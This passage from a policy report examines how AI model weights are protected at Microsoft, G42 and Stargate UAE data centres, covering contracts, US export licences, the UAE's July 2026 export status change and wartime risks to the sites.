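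Smith's seat on G42's board gives Microsoft a little more influence. He can ask questions about G42's plans and object to them, but he has one vote on a board that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Emirati security agencies would have no reason to bring a secret operation to the board.

### Objections in Congress

McCaul complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the agreement. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), they accepted that Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42 in the first phase. They wrote that negotiations on the second phase were already under way and that this phase would need "significantly more robust" safeguards.

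The chairmen asked the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the work of the American intelligence agencies, to assess G42's links with the Chinese Communist Party and army before G42 received any technology, services or research. They also asked for a briefing on the safeguards before the administration approved the second phase. They were concerned partly because the UAE's president had visited Beijing weeks earlier and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They also cited G42's continuing ties to Chinese entities and its past work in digital surveillance.

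A committee aide said that, based on conversations with Microsoft, the lawmakers expected the company to export both model weights and restricted chips for training, according to Alper and Bing. Bloomberg (2024) reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would fully separate from China.

In reply, Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy told Bloomberg that the company was working closely with the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, and that "US national security will continue to be a principal priority." He did not address the request for an intelligence assessment or offer to publish the safeguards. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said that the two countries had made substantial progress on controlling critical technologies. Microsoft said in its November 2025 post that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting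 the IGAA, and had changed the text in response to their suggestions. That is compatible with McCaul's complaint, which was about what the administration had told Congress. The chairmen also mentioned "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft.

The letter concentrated on China. The chairmen did not ask what would happen if the Emirati government wanted the weights for itself.

### The first licence and a visit to the site

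In September 2024, two months after the letter, the Commerce Department approved an export licence for a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which broke the story in December, does not mention an intelligence assessment. Its sources said Microsoft must keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo (Group D:5, which includes China), anyone on the BIS list of restricted parties and people under US Treasury sanctions. For China, the ban covers people physically in the country, the government and anyone who works for an organisation with its headquarters there. Nobody may use the site to train models for people from Group D:5 countries.

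The UAE is not in Group D:5. CSIS lists it under D:4, a separate category in the same rules, so the reported conditions would not keep out an Emirati engineer or official. They help protect the weights from China but leave it to the contract and Microsoft's own security to limit the UAE's access.

Reporters differ on who received the first chips. Albergotti wrote in mid-September that Washington had approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 itself earlier that year, while Axios described a licence for a facility operated by Microsoft. They may have been writing about two separate approvals. The recipient matters because a licence to Microsoft gives control of the chips to a company that is subject to American courts.

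Albergotti also described the precautions at G42's data centres. G42 physically separated the computing equipment from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an attacker could not use a weakness in one to reach the other. It screened customers, staff and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work there. It recorded activity in detail to detect, for example, a customer training a very large model, and it hired US Defense Department contractors to try to break in. The account relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter. These precautions would hinder a Chinese spy, but they do little to restrain G42 or its chairman, because G42 itself does the screening and monitoring.

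The best outside evidence comes from a delegation of American scholars who visited the UAE in October 2024. They toured a 21 MW data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and G42 showed them documents about its security. Four of them, from CSIS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the CSIS report on the UAE.

According to those documents, G42 had adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security and privacy measures. The catalogue has over a thousand entries, counting enhancements to its basic controls, so the figure means little without a list of the controls G42 chose. The documents also covered export-licence duties, such as inspections and record-keeping. The scholars judged the controls consistent with normal commercial practice but could not fully verify them, because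 the value of a security measure often depends on technical details that a visitor does not see.

The UAE government paid travel and accommodation costs for some of the visiting scholars, and its embassy suggested some of the meetings. RAND paid for its own participants. CSIS funded the research and writing, and the UAE had no say in the text. In their report, the scholars still questioned whether G42 had really given up its Chinese shareholdings and called for caution. But a guided tour of one site could not reveal hidden equipment or show who was able to copy files.

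A G42 executive complained to the scholars that compliance made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors, which suggests that the controls had some substance. But he had an interest in saying so, because he wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on data centres everywhere.

### More chips, and whose models they run

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as newer GB300 chips. Microsoft called the safeguards attached to them "updated and stringent" but did not publish them.

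These figures sound larger than they are because the A100 dates from 2020. On the performance measure that US export rules use, one H100 counts for about three A100s. The two sets of licences together come to roughly 26,000 H100s, about a quarter of what Microsoft's three planned sites, with 160 MW in total, could hold. Even the chips in the first set would be enough to run many copies of a very large model.

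Microsoft also wrote that it was "using these GPUs to provide access to" advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. Inference requires the weights on site, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights were probably in the UAE by November 2025.

Some American developers' private weights are very likely in the UAE, but nothing Microsoft has published shows how close those models are to the best available. Microsoft may serve some of the models it listed from abroad, though it would not need Emirati GPUs for those. It also did not name versions, so the copies in the UAE could be frontier models or smaller and older ones.

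Later announcements are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. In July 2026 the Abu Dhabi government extended Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to 35,000 employees, according to The National's *G42 and Microsoft deepen partnership to keep sensitive AI data* (2026). The same day, Microsoft and a G42 company called Inception42 announced that their software agents would work together, with data processed inside the country. Agents built on Inception42's platform access models through Compass, which Zawya's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* describes as a "sovereign model and infrastructure layer" belonging to Core42, another G42 company. The companies did not name the models. If Compass ran a private American model on Core42's own servers, G42 would hold the weights itself.

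Neither company has announced the start of the second phase. Yet advanced chips have reached the UAE, and model weights very probably have too, which is much of what Smith said that phase might involve. Microsoft apparently has custody of both. Under the contract, that is very different from transferring them to G42, but the difference matters less for an Emirati prosecutor.

The parties to the IGAA are Microsoft and G42, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not normally use it to claim damages from G42 if their models' weights were stolen. They would have to rely on their own contracts with Microsoft or persuade Microsoft to bring the case.

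### The partnership in 2026

In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced a further 200 MW of capacity from Khazna, due to start coming online before the end of 2026, according to a company statement carried by Zawya. Smith said the cybersecurity and physical security work Microsoft did to win its licences would help other large cloud companies expand in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

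In September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, Microsoft announced a "new framework" for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*). The framework came with new multi-billion-dollar spending in the region (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East*). There is no public sign that it amends the IGAA or adds a government to it.

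Neither company appears to have published a rule on model weights since the contract took effect. In a November 2025 post, Microsoft listed cybersecurity, physical security and technology transfer among the subjects of the IGAA but did not mention weights. It also reported that its Emirati operation had grown to almost 1,000 employees and related staff of 40 nationalities, but did not say how many of them had access to the servers.

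## Who will control Stargate UAE, and what has the war with Iran changed?

OpenAI's plans for Abu Dhabi are much larger than Microsoft's, but the companies involved have disclosed even less about what they have promised. President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the 5 GW campus on 15 May 2025, during Trump's state visit. A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus.

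The two governments published slightly different accounts of the unveiling. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the UAE would take "stringent measures to prevent diversion", and quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the agreement's "strong security guarantees". Neither passage appears in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which carries the Emirati state news agency's text. An editor may have left them out only to shorten the article. Both governments said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the computing power was for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

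The American guarantees were about diversion, which in this debate usually means the diversion of chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, played down that risk, saying AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National (2025). Server racks are too large to smuggle that way, but a copy of OpenAI's model weights would fit on storage drives small enough to carry in a briefcase.

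### How the partners divide the work

G42 will build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the joint announcement on Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the network and its security. The announcement doesn't state a task for SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is also a partner in Stargate's American data centres. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), and in May 2025 the partners had not finalised anything beyond the first 200 MW.

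The companies have not explained how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work of operating Stargate UAE. At the first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle provides the computing service and OpenAI uses it. The same arrangement in Abu Dhabi would put Oracle's staff in charge of the machines that hold OpenAI's weights. OpenAI would depend on Oracle's hiring, passwords and guards as well as on G42's building.

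Cisco is contributing "zero-trust security", a design in which every user and machine must prove its identity for each request, even from inside the network. It would stop a maintenance worker who plugged a laptop into a spare network socket from reaching the servers. It would do much less against an administrator with valid credentials who copied the weights for the security services, or against someone who opened a server and tampered with the hardware.

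### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI does not explain why it thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips. American officials first described a different arrangement. Sacks said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report. In October 2025, the first licences of Trump's second term for Nvidia chips in the UAE went to American companies, including Oracle, and none went to G42.

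G42's own licence, for up to 35,000 GB300s, came a month later, and the company said it would speed up Stargate UAE (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025). In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that the first shipments of American chips would equip the campus's first 200 MW (Ildenaro.it, *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*).

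That licence alone would not have been enough. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips. G42's 35,000 would fill about a third of that, so either G42 obtained more or another company, perhaps Oracle, owns the rest. G42 could have obtained more under the May 2025 accord, in which Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth for G42, enough to fill the first phase in one year.

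Since July 2026, a Commerce Department rule has let G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive top AI chips without individual licences, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). That status ends in April 2027 unless the department renews it or the two become American companies. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American firm. A sale would give American courts more power over G42, the site's landlord, but would not change Emirati prosecutors' power over the site.

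G42's ownership of the chips would fit the policy Lutnick described to lawmakers a few weeks after Trump's trip. He said allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", with an approved American company also running the cloud. This policy relies on an American operator to protect the weights, whoever owns the hardware.

While the cluster runs normally, ownership of the chips should make little difference to the security of the weights, because the operator controls the accounts that can copy them. It would matter more if something broke or the partners fell out. An owner can expect a say in who repairs its servers and what happens to failed parts. If OpenAI left or stopped paying rent, G42 could ask for its machines back, and OpenAI would have to erase them first. After a breach, American courts could order Oracle to remove or surrender chips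 it owned. If G42 owned them, Washington would mostly have to rely on withholding the next shipment.

### What the companies have said about security and models

OpenAI gave few details of security when it announced the project in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. It said that it had developed the agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government" and that the wider Stargate programme would help allies gain access to AI "responsibly and securely", but it did not mention model weights. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the project "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty".

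Sovereignty could make the model weights harder to protect. OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". A government that buys sovereign AI usually wants its data to stay on its soil and under its own law, and it may also want the service to continue if a foreign supplier or government tries to cut it off. But OpenAI can protect its weights best if it can withdraw them at any time. The partners could reconcile these aims by giving the UAE control of its data and OpenAI control of the model, though they have not published such terms.

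G42 has said slightly more, mainly about chips. Xiao told Bloomberg that the American approvals came with security conditions, and that G42 already had safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access. The Commerce Department required "rigorous security and reporting" and said its export control bureau, BIS, would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

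Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, the UAE's interior minister, went further in a February 2026 speech, saying that the country treats the data of nations and companies like embassies protected by law, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*. If Emirati law gave Stargate UAE an embassy's protection, the police could not enter without permission, but a speech alone would not give an engineer there legal grounds to refuse a search warrant.

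The partners' plans suggest that the site will be used for inference. They promised "low latency inferencing", meaning answers with little delay, and OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide in the UAE. The site could still be used for training, since GB300 chips can do both. Training a new frontier model in Abu Dhabi would be riskier, because the site would hold weights OpenAI had not yet released, along with the code and data used to make them.

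OpenAI has not said which models it will run at Stargate UAE. Ellison has promised the most advanced models, but OpenAI could provide them without keeping frontier weights in Abu Dhabi, by running smaller models locally and sending difficult requests abroad. Customers who want their data to stay in the country might refuse that.

### How the known terms compare with Microsoft's

The Stargate UAE partners have not announced a contract like the IGAA between Microsoft and G42. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the IGAA among the country's assurances, along with a G42 pilot called the Common Operating Picture, which is meant to let US partners see how American chips in the UAE are used. The document lists no contract that would protect OpenAI's model weights. The partners may have a private one, and OpenAI's and Oracle's general terms with G42 probably include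 some security duties.

| Point | Microsoft and G42 | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Main assurance | IGAA, a binding contract between the companies | Accord between the two governments; any security contract between the companies is unknown |
| Full text | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle; their division of work is unknown |
| Chip owner | Microsoft (likely) | G42 (likely) |
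| Chinese technology | G42 stops using Huawei equipment | The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China |
| Customers | G42 checks who they are | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with checks that the two governments develop together |
| Training by Chinese firms | Forbidden | Unknown, apart from general American export rules |
| Use for surveillance | Forbidden to G42 | Unknown |
| Sharing with governments or militaries | G42 must ask permission | Unknown |
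| Audits | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | BIS monitors G42's export conditions; OpenAI's and Oracle's rights are unknown |
| Security standard | Meets or exceeds US standards in several areas | "Strong security guarantees", with no published detail |
| Penalty for a breach | Payment, through arbitration in London | Unknown between the companies; Washington can withhold chips |
| Rule on model weights | None published | None published |

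Most of the terms that would let a company act against G42 over Stargate UAE are unknown. Washington can threaten the chip supply for both Stargate UAE and Microsoft's arrangement with G42, but only Microsoft is known to have its own way to seek a penalty. Some Trump administration officials thought the security conditions for the chips in the May 2025 accord weren't detailed enough, according to NDTV. They were worried about China, and the accord probably contained little about a threat from the UAE itself.

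The IGAA would not be a complete model for Stargate UAE even if OpenAI had a copy. It mostly restricts G42 as a customer and reseller, whereas at Stargate UAE G42 would be the landlord and probably the chip owner. OpenAI would therefore need rules on entry, repairs, construction and the return of equipment. Like Microsoft, OpenAI would also have a reason to avoid a quarrel, because the deal that gives it a cluster in Abu Dhabi commits the UAE to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

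### The state of construction in late 2026

The first 200 MW did not appear to be running in mid-November 2026. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* had put the opening in the third quarter, and in January Xiao hoped to open earlier. In February, the month the war with Iran began, he told a conference in Dubai that by summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter.

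Epoch AI expects the 200 MW to come from two buildings of about 100 MW each. Both were partly complete in its satellite image of November 2025, which showed no clear sign of work on others. It based its estimated opening date of December 2026 partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman project ran more than a year late. El Colombiano's wartime report that the first phase was almost finished fits Epoch AI's estimate. The buildings will also need chips. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but the embassy does not say which site received them.

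The embassy's larger figure of 500 MW coming online in 2026 is for the whole campus, so it could include other tenants' buildings. But at about 100 MW each, the extra 300 MW would need three more buildings. Epoch AI estimates that each takes about a year and a half to build, so any started after its November 2025 image would not be finished until 2027. Unless other buildings were already under way outside the area Epoch AI watched, 200 MW is the safer figure for 2026.

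On 4 November OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, told the Emirati state news agency WAM that the company had recently announced four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). He did not announce that any part of Stargate UAE had opened. If the site is still idle, it probably holds none of OpenAI's model weights, though Microsoft's Emirati data centres probably do. OpenAI can still refuse to load its models until it gets the terms it wants.

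### The strikes and the redesign

Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. In March 2026 these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. The video included what they claimed was a map of the building site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

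Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, according to a September Reuters report in The Straits Times that cited two people familiar with the matter. The location had not previously been public. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. No one has suggested that the troops would guard the cluster, and their presence gives Iran another reason to fire in that direction.

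Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the 5 GW campus, planned as a single 10-square-mile site, would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Designers are considering interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may put some facilities underground. For the most sensitive data, such as the military's, they are considering sites inside mountains, which the UAE has in the north and northeast.

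The government has not confirmed any of this, and Reuters could not establish how close it was to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI reported good progress. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not reply. The account is more credible than a single leak because its sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, but all of them spoke anonymously.

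### More sites, soldiers and evacuations

Dispersal would make it harder for one strike to destroy the computing power, but it would also make the weights harder to guard, since each site that serves a model needs its own copy. If builders spread the remaining 4 GW over eight sites, OpenAI or another tenant might need eight sets of guards, cameras and trusted engineers, and would have to inspect construction in eight places. Dispersal suits inference better than training, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, which is difficult over long distances, while separate sites can answer requests independently. Dispersed sites would therefore probably hold more copies of finished models.

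A developer could keep its most capable model at one heavily guarded site and run weaker ones elsewhere. That would leave fewer places to defend against theft, but a single missile could interrupt access to the best model, which dispersal is supposed to prevent.

Underground halls have fewer entrances, so guards could control them more easily. They would also be harder for outsiders to watch. Epoch AI tracks the current site by satellite, but images of a hall inside a mountain would show little more than a road and a doorway. The builders would have more places to hide equipment, and the operator might struggle to inspect every tunnel and cable duct.

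Air defence brings in people whom an American operator cannot turn away. Interceptors and jammers need crews, who would probably come from the Emirati armed forces and might have to be on or beside the site at all hours. Their commanders could close roads, order staff out or demand access to a roof, often for good reasons. Soldiers at the entrance would have alarmed the operator's security team in the United States before the war, but with air defences in place they would be routine, and they could provide cover for an intelligence officer. Jamming might also interfere with the satellite link the operator would use to watch the site if the host's telephone lines failed.

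Mountain sites for military data raise a further problem. If the Emirati armed forces wanted to use an American model on files that could not leave such a site, the developer would have to place the model's weights inside a facility that the Emirati military had good reason to close to foreigners.

War could also force the operator's staff to leave. American companies might evacuate their engineers within hours, or the US government might tell its citizens to leave. Guards, technicians and soldiers from the host state could remain, and they would control the building even if the operator still held the passwords. If the power had failed, the weights would be fairly safe, because only encrypted copies would remain.

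An evacuated site that kept running would be more dangerous. The operator could manage the servers from Virginia without customers noticing, but it would have no trusted staff there to see who opened a rack. The operator could shut the machines down or erase the model weights before its staff left. That might cut off Emirati ministries and hospitals during an attack, so the government would have strong reasons to resist.

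Repairs after a strike carry a similar risk. Firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews may be the first to enter a damaged hall, and an operator abroad might not be able to account for every server they remove. Amazon has not described any theft from its damaged Gulf sites, but servers holding the weights of frontier models would be a far more attractive target for thieves.

Before an emergency, an operator at Stargate UAE would need to settle who may stay on the site, when it may switch off the machines, and who collects the damaged drives. The natural place for these terms is the lease, which OpenAI had still not signed in mid-September.

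## What do US export rules and agreements between governments require?

The companies keep their contracts private, but the American government publishes its export rules. These rules mostly concern chips, but they also matter for model weights because a government that can refuse to export chips can demand a lot in return, including protection for the models that run on them.

### How a chip licence works

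A licence permits a particular shipment or series of shipments. The exporter applies to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. For AI chips, the exporter is usually Nvidia, a server maker or an American cloud company sending hardware to its own site abroad. The application names the chips, the company that will receive them and the expected users. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

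BIS can write licence conditions about guards, staff, customers, record-keeping and inspections. It could also require an operator to keep model weights out of reach of local employees, but none of the conditions reported so far does this. The conditions on Microsoft's 2024 licence targeted people and customers linked to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rules still apply after the chips arrive. The recipient needs permission to send them to a third country or transfer them to another party in the same country. If someone breaks a condition, BIS can suspend or revoke the licence without notice. It can fine the offender up to twice the value of the transaction, and prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. At a rough price of $30,000 a chip, an order of 35,000 chips costs about $1 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which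 would hurt even G42. BIS can also bar a foreign company from receiving American goods, which an AI company that relies on Nvidia would fear more than a fine.

These penalties apply to the companies involved in the export. If an Emirati intelligence agency copied a model, the operator might have broken a security condition, but the agency would hold no licence for BIS to revoke. The US government could punish the state only by blocking later shipments.

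### From the 2023 chip rule to the diffusion rule

The United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to the Gulf states, among others. BIS used country lists that it already kept for other purposes. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain were all in Country Group D:4, which lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology. By 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

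In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the weights of some AI models as well as chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, added those weights to the list of controlled goods and technology under the code 4E091. The rule also divided the world into three tiers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes them as 18 close allies with preferential access to chips, arms-embargoed countries with almost none, and everyone else under caps. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the capped tier.

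The code covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could do that many operations in about a month. Developers would have needed a licence or an exemption to send such weights abroad.

Washington decides on a chip licence when the hardware ships, and the hardware then runs for years. A control on weights would have let it decide again each time a developer wanted to load a new model's weights at a site in Abu Dhabi. BIS could then have tightened its conditions as models became more dangerous or as relations with the host country changed.

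The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May, the same day President Trump helped to unveil the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally deleted the rule, including its entry for model weights, in November 2026.

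### Three agreements between governments

The administration focused on deals with individual governments. The UAE and the United States agreed on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE Embassy calls it a framework that sets a global benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". The phrase "AI models" is the closest that any official account of these agreements comes to mentioning model weights. The phrase could refer to protecting weights from theft, but nobody has published a security standard, a duty to report breaches or a promise by the UAE to limit its own legal powers.

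The Saudi government signed a similar agreement, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, in Washington on 18 November 2025. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence, presumably China's. Governments normally use such memoranda for commitments they do not intend to enforce in court.

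On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that want to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, by signing a declaration of shared aims. The other members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands. Membership may make it harder for Abu Dhabi to move closer to China later, but it gives an American developer no rights over a building in the UAE.

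| Agreement | Who signed | Does it bind? | Is the text public? | Does it mention weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | The two governments | Probably only politically | The Commerce Department issued a framework document; detailed terms such as chip numbers are unpublished | No known mention; the embassy's summary refers to "AI models" |
| US-Saudi Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, November 2025 | The US secretary of state and the Saudi foreign minister | Probably only politically | Official summaries only | No known mention |
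| Pax Silica Declaration, signed by the UAE in January 2026 | The UAE, with the United States and other members | Only politically | Yes | No known mention |

A partnership of this kind still matters because Washington can act on it through decisions that do bind companies. The clearest example came on 19 November 2025, a day after the Saudi signing, when Washington approved chips for G42 and Humain. Each company could buy computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

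When the Commerce Department announced the approvals, BIS was still "engaging" with both companies about the security and reporting requirements, Pietsch reported. Announcing the sale before setting the final terms must have weakened Washington's position in the talks. It has not published the terms since. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sale, called the requirement a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish it so that other companies could plan. The first advanced Nvidia chips reached the UAE by May 2026, about six months after the approval.

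### The UAE's new status in July 2026

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule in the Federal Register that took effect on 10 July 2026, took the UAE off the lists for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons. It also moved the country to Country Group A:5, which consists of Washington's closest partners in export control. The UAE is now grouped with European countries, South Korea and India, after previously sharing a group with China and Yemen, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

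Normally, the UAE's move to A:5 would have ended the licence requirement for chips, since it applies only to countries on the lists the UAE had just left. BIS therefore wrote a separate requirement for the UAE into the rule. Chips sent there still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved names.

| Approved to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence | Until when |
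|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | No end date |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it or they become US companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |

The agencies' approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Other firms can ask BIS to add them, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department, which normally reviews licence applications, no part in that decision. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, the AI investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon heads.

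The exceptions cover G42 and all the American companies known to operate or plan large AI clusters in the UAE. Until July, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had to get licences from the Commerce Department, a process that the Hindustan Times described as laborious and often delayed. The law still requires licences for chips, but no longer at the sites where the weights of frontier models are most likely to be.

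The rule also made it easier for the Emirati state to use a stolen model. A shortage of advanced chips would once have hindered a military or intelligence unit that wanted to run such a model, but Emirati ministries and the armed forces can now buy the chips without US government approval.

BIS justified the administration's decision by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investment in the United States and its commitment to effective export controls. The Hindustan Times reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and that its officials had lobbied the White House directly once the war began. The newspaper also noted that Sheikh Tahnoon and others had agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats called this a conflict of interest, which the White House denied. None of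 these reasons is based on a published assessment of how well the UAE protects model weights.

### What is left of the security conditions

The July rule does not mention the conditions on licences that BIS had already issued. Under section 750.7, a general provision of the export regulations, the exporter and the foreign recipient are no longer bound by a licence's conditions once the licensed goods become eligible for export without a licence. On a plain reading, this released Microsoft from the conditions on its earlier chips and G42 from those on its 35,000 chips, though both can still be held liable for breaches before 10 July. BIS may have kept some conditions in force through private undertakings, but it has not announced any.

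Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected the idea that security would slip. "We are still going to implement what we designed," he said in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He meant the Regulated Technology Environment, G42's compliance system for American chips, which he traced to the assurance agreement with Microsoft. Al Kaissi has good reason to keep his word, since G42 wants to stay on the approved list. But his statement is not binding, and G42 could drop a control that a licence would have required it to keep.

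The US government still has some legal leverage. G42 and Core42 must satisfy it again by April 2027, and BIS judges applicants partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record". BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as the law allows for export controls, so it could remove a company from the list just as quickly. Controls on dangerous end uses still apply to approved companies. For example, they require a licence for chips meant for Chinese companies, wherever the chips are going.

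Withdrawing approval is a much cruder tool than enforcing a licence condition, though. If G42 let unvetted technicians into a hall after promising not to, it would commit an offence under a licence with a condition on staff, and BIS could fine the company while the cluster kept running. Under the current arrangement, the lapse would probably break no American rule unless the technicians came from a restricted country or another control was breached. BIS could threaten to take G42 off the list, but it would hesitate to remove the company over a minor lapse, because that would delay hardware for a project that the administration strongly supports.

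The American companies face even less pressure because their approval has no end date. But they are still subject to American courts and have their own interest in guarding their models, so the loss of conditions probably matters less for Microsoft and OpenAI than for G42.

Nobody outside the government seems to know how G42 could "become" an American company. According to EnterpriseAM, export control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. Becoming American might mean registering the company in an American state, selling a majority of the shares, or placing the sensitive parts under a separate American board. G42 could register a holding company in Delaware within days without reducing its chairman's influence. A majority sale to American investors would change who appoints the managers. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become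 mostly American-owned, the Hindustan Times reported, citing people familiar with the discussions.

Saudi Arabia received no such upgrade, so its companies still need licences and Humain remains bound by whatever conditions BIS attached to its chips. The United States therefore now has firmer legal control over Humain, which has barely begun to build, than over the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE. That may change, because Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states.

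### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened part of the system again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere in the world may supply without a licence to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units on the government's performance scale, or about 760 H100 chips.

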